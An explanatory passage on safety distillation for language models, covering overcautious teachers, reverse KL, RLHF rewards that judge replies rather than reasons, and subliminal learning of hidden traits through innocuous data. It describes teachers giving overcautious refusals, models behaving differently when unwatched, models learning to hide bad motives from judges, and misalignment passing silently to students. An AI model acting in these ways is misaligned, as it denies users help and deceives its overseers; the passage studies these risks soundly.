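A teacher that reads only a rule can have weaknesses that show up in safety training. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026), reading a constitution made the teacher's replies short and overcautious, and reverse KL pushed the student further in that direction. *PolicyAlign* (2026) favors reverse KL for nearly the same effect, since it concentrates the student on what the teacher is confident about and keeps it away from unsafe replies. Whether this helps depends on what the teacher is confident about. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* first fine-tunes the teacher to correct its overcaution, and reports gains in both safety and helpfulness.

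*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) deals with overcaution by giving the teacher different instructions for harmful and harmless requests. It chooses the instructions by measuring how often each candidate turns the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones.

*EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in an unsafe response. If the student has already written half of the pupil's dishonest note, even a teacher with the rule in its prompt tends to predict the rest. The instructions also change the teacher's style, so many of the weights concern phrasing rather than safety.

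### What each signal leaves unjudged

In RLHF, people judge a model's reply, not its reasons for giving it. If a pupil asks for a note that would deceive a teacher, a model might offer to write an honest one because it doesn't want the teacher deceived, or because the request looks like a test of the model. Raters would give both replies the same label, though the two models may act differently when nobody seems to be watching.

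Filtered rationales put reasons into the training text, but the filter can't establish that those reasons are sound. A rationale can cite the right policy and still have no influence on the reply that follows. Judging the reasoning more strictly is risky because a model that loses reward for stating a bad motive may learn to leave it out. Guan and colleagues therefore hid the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning, so nothing in that stage corrects a bad rationale when the reply is acceptable.

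Distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so it doesn't correct the teacher's faults. Some of these faults can pass to the student through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even through mathematical rationales filtered for correct answers. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

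A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Let the student start at parameters θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, with Δ small. The KL divergence between them on any text is then about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is a matrix that depends on the text and for which ΔᵀFΔ is never negative. The student's first step towards the teacher is δ = ηFΔ, with η the learning rate, so

δ · Δ = η ΔᵀFΔ ≥ 0

The step can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and it usually moves them closer, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for a single small step. More generally, a hidden behavior that a teacher shows only in rare situations can pass to its student through data that looks harmless.

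In self-distillation, the teacher and student always share an origin, and on-policy distillation works best when they are closely related. A teacher's faults are therefore most likely to spread under the same conditions that make it effective. Inspecting the training text is not enough, so developers need to test the teacher's conduct before training and the student's afterwards.
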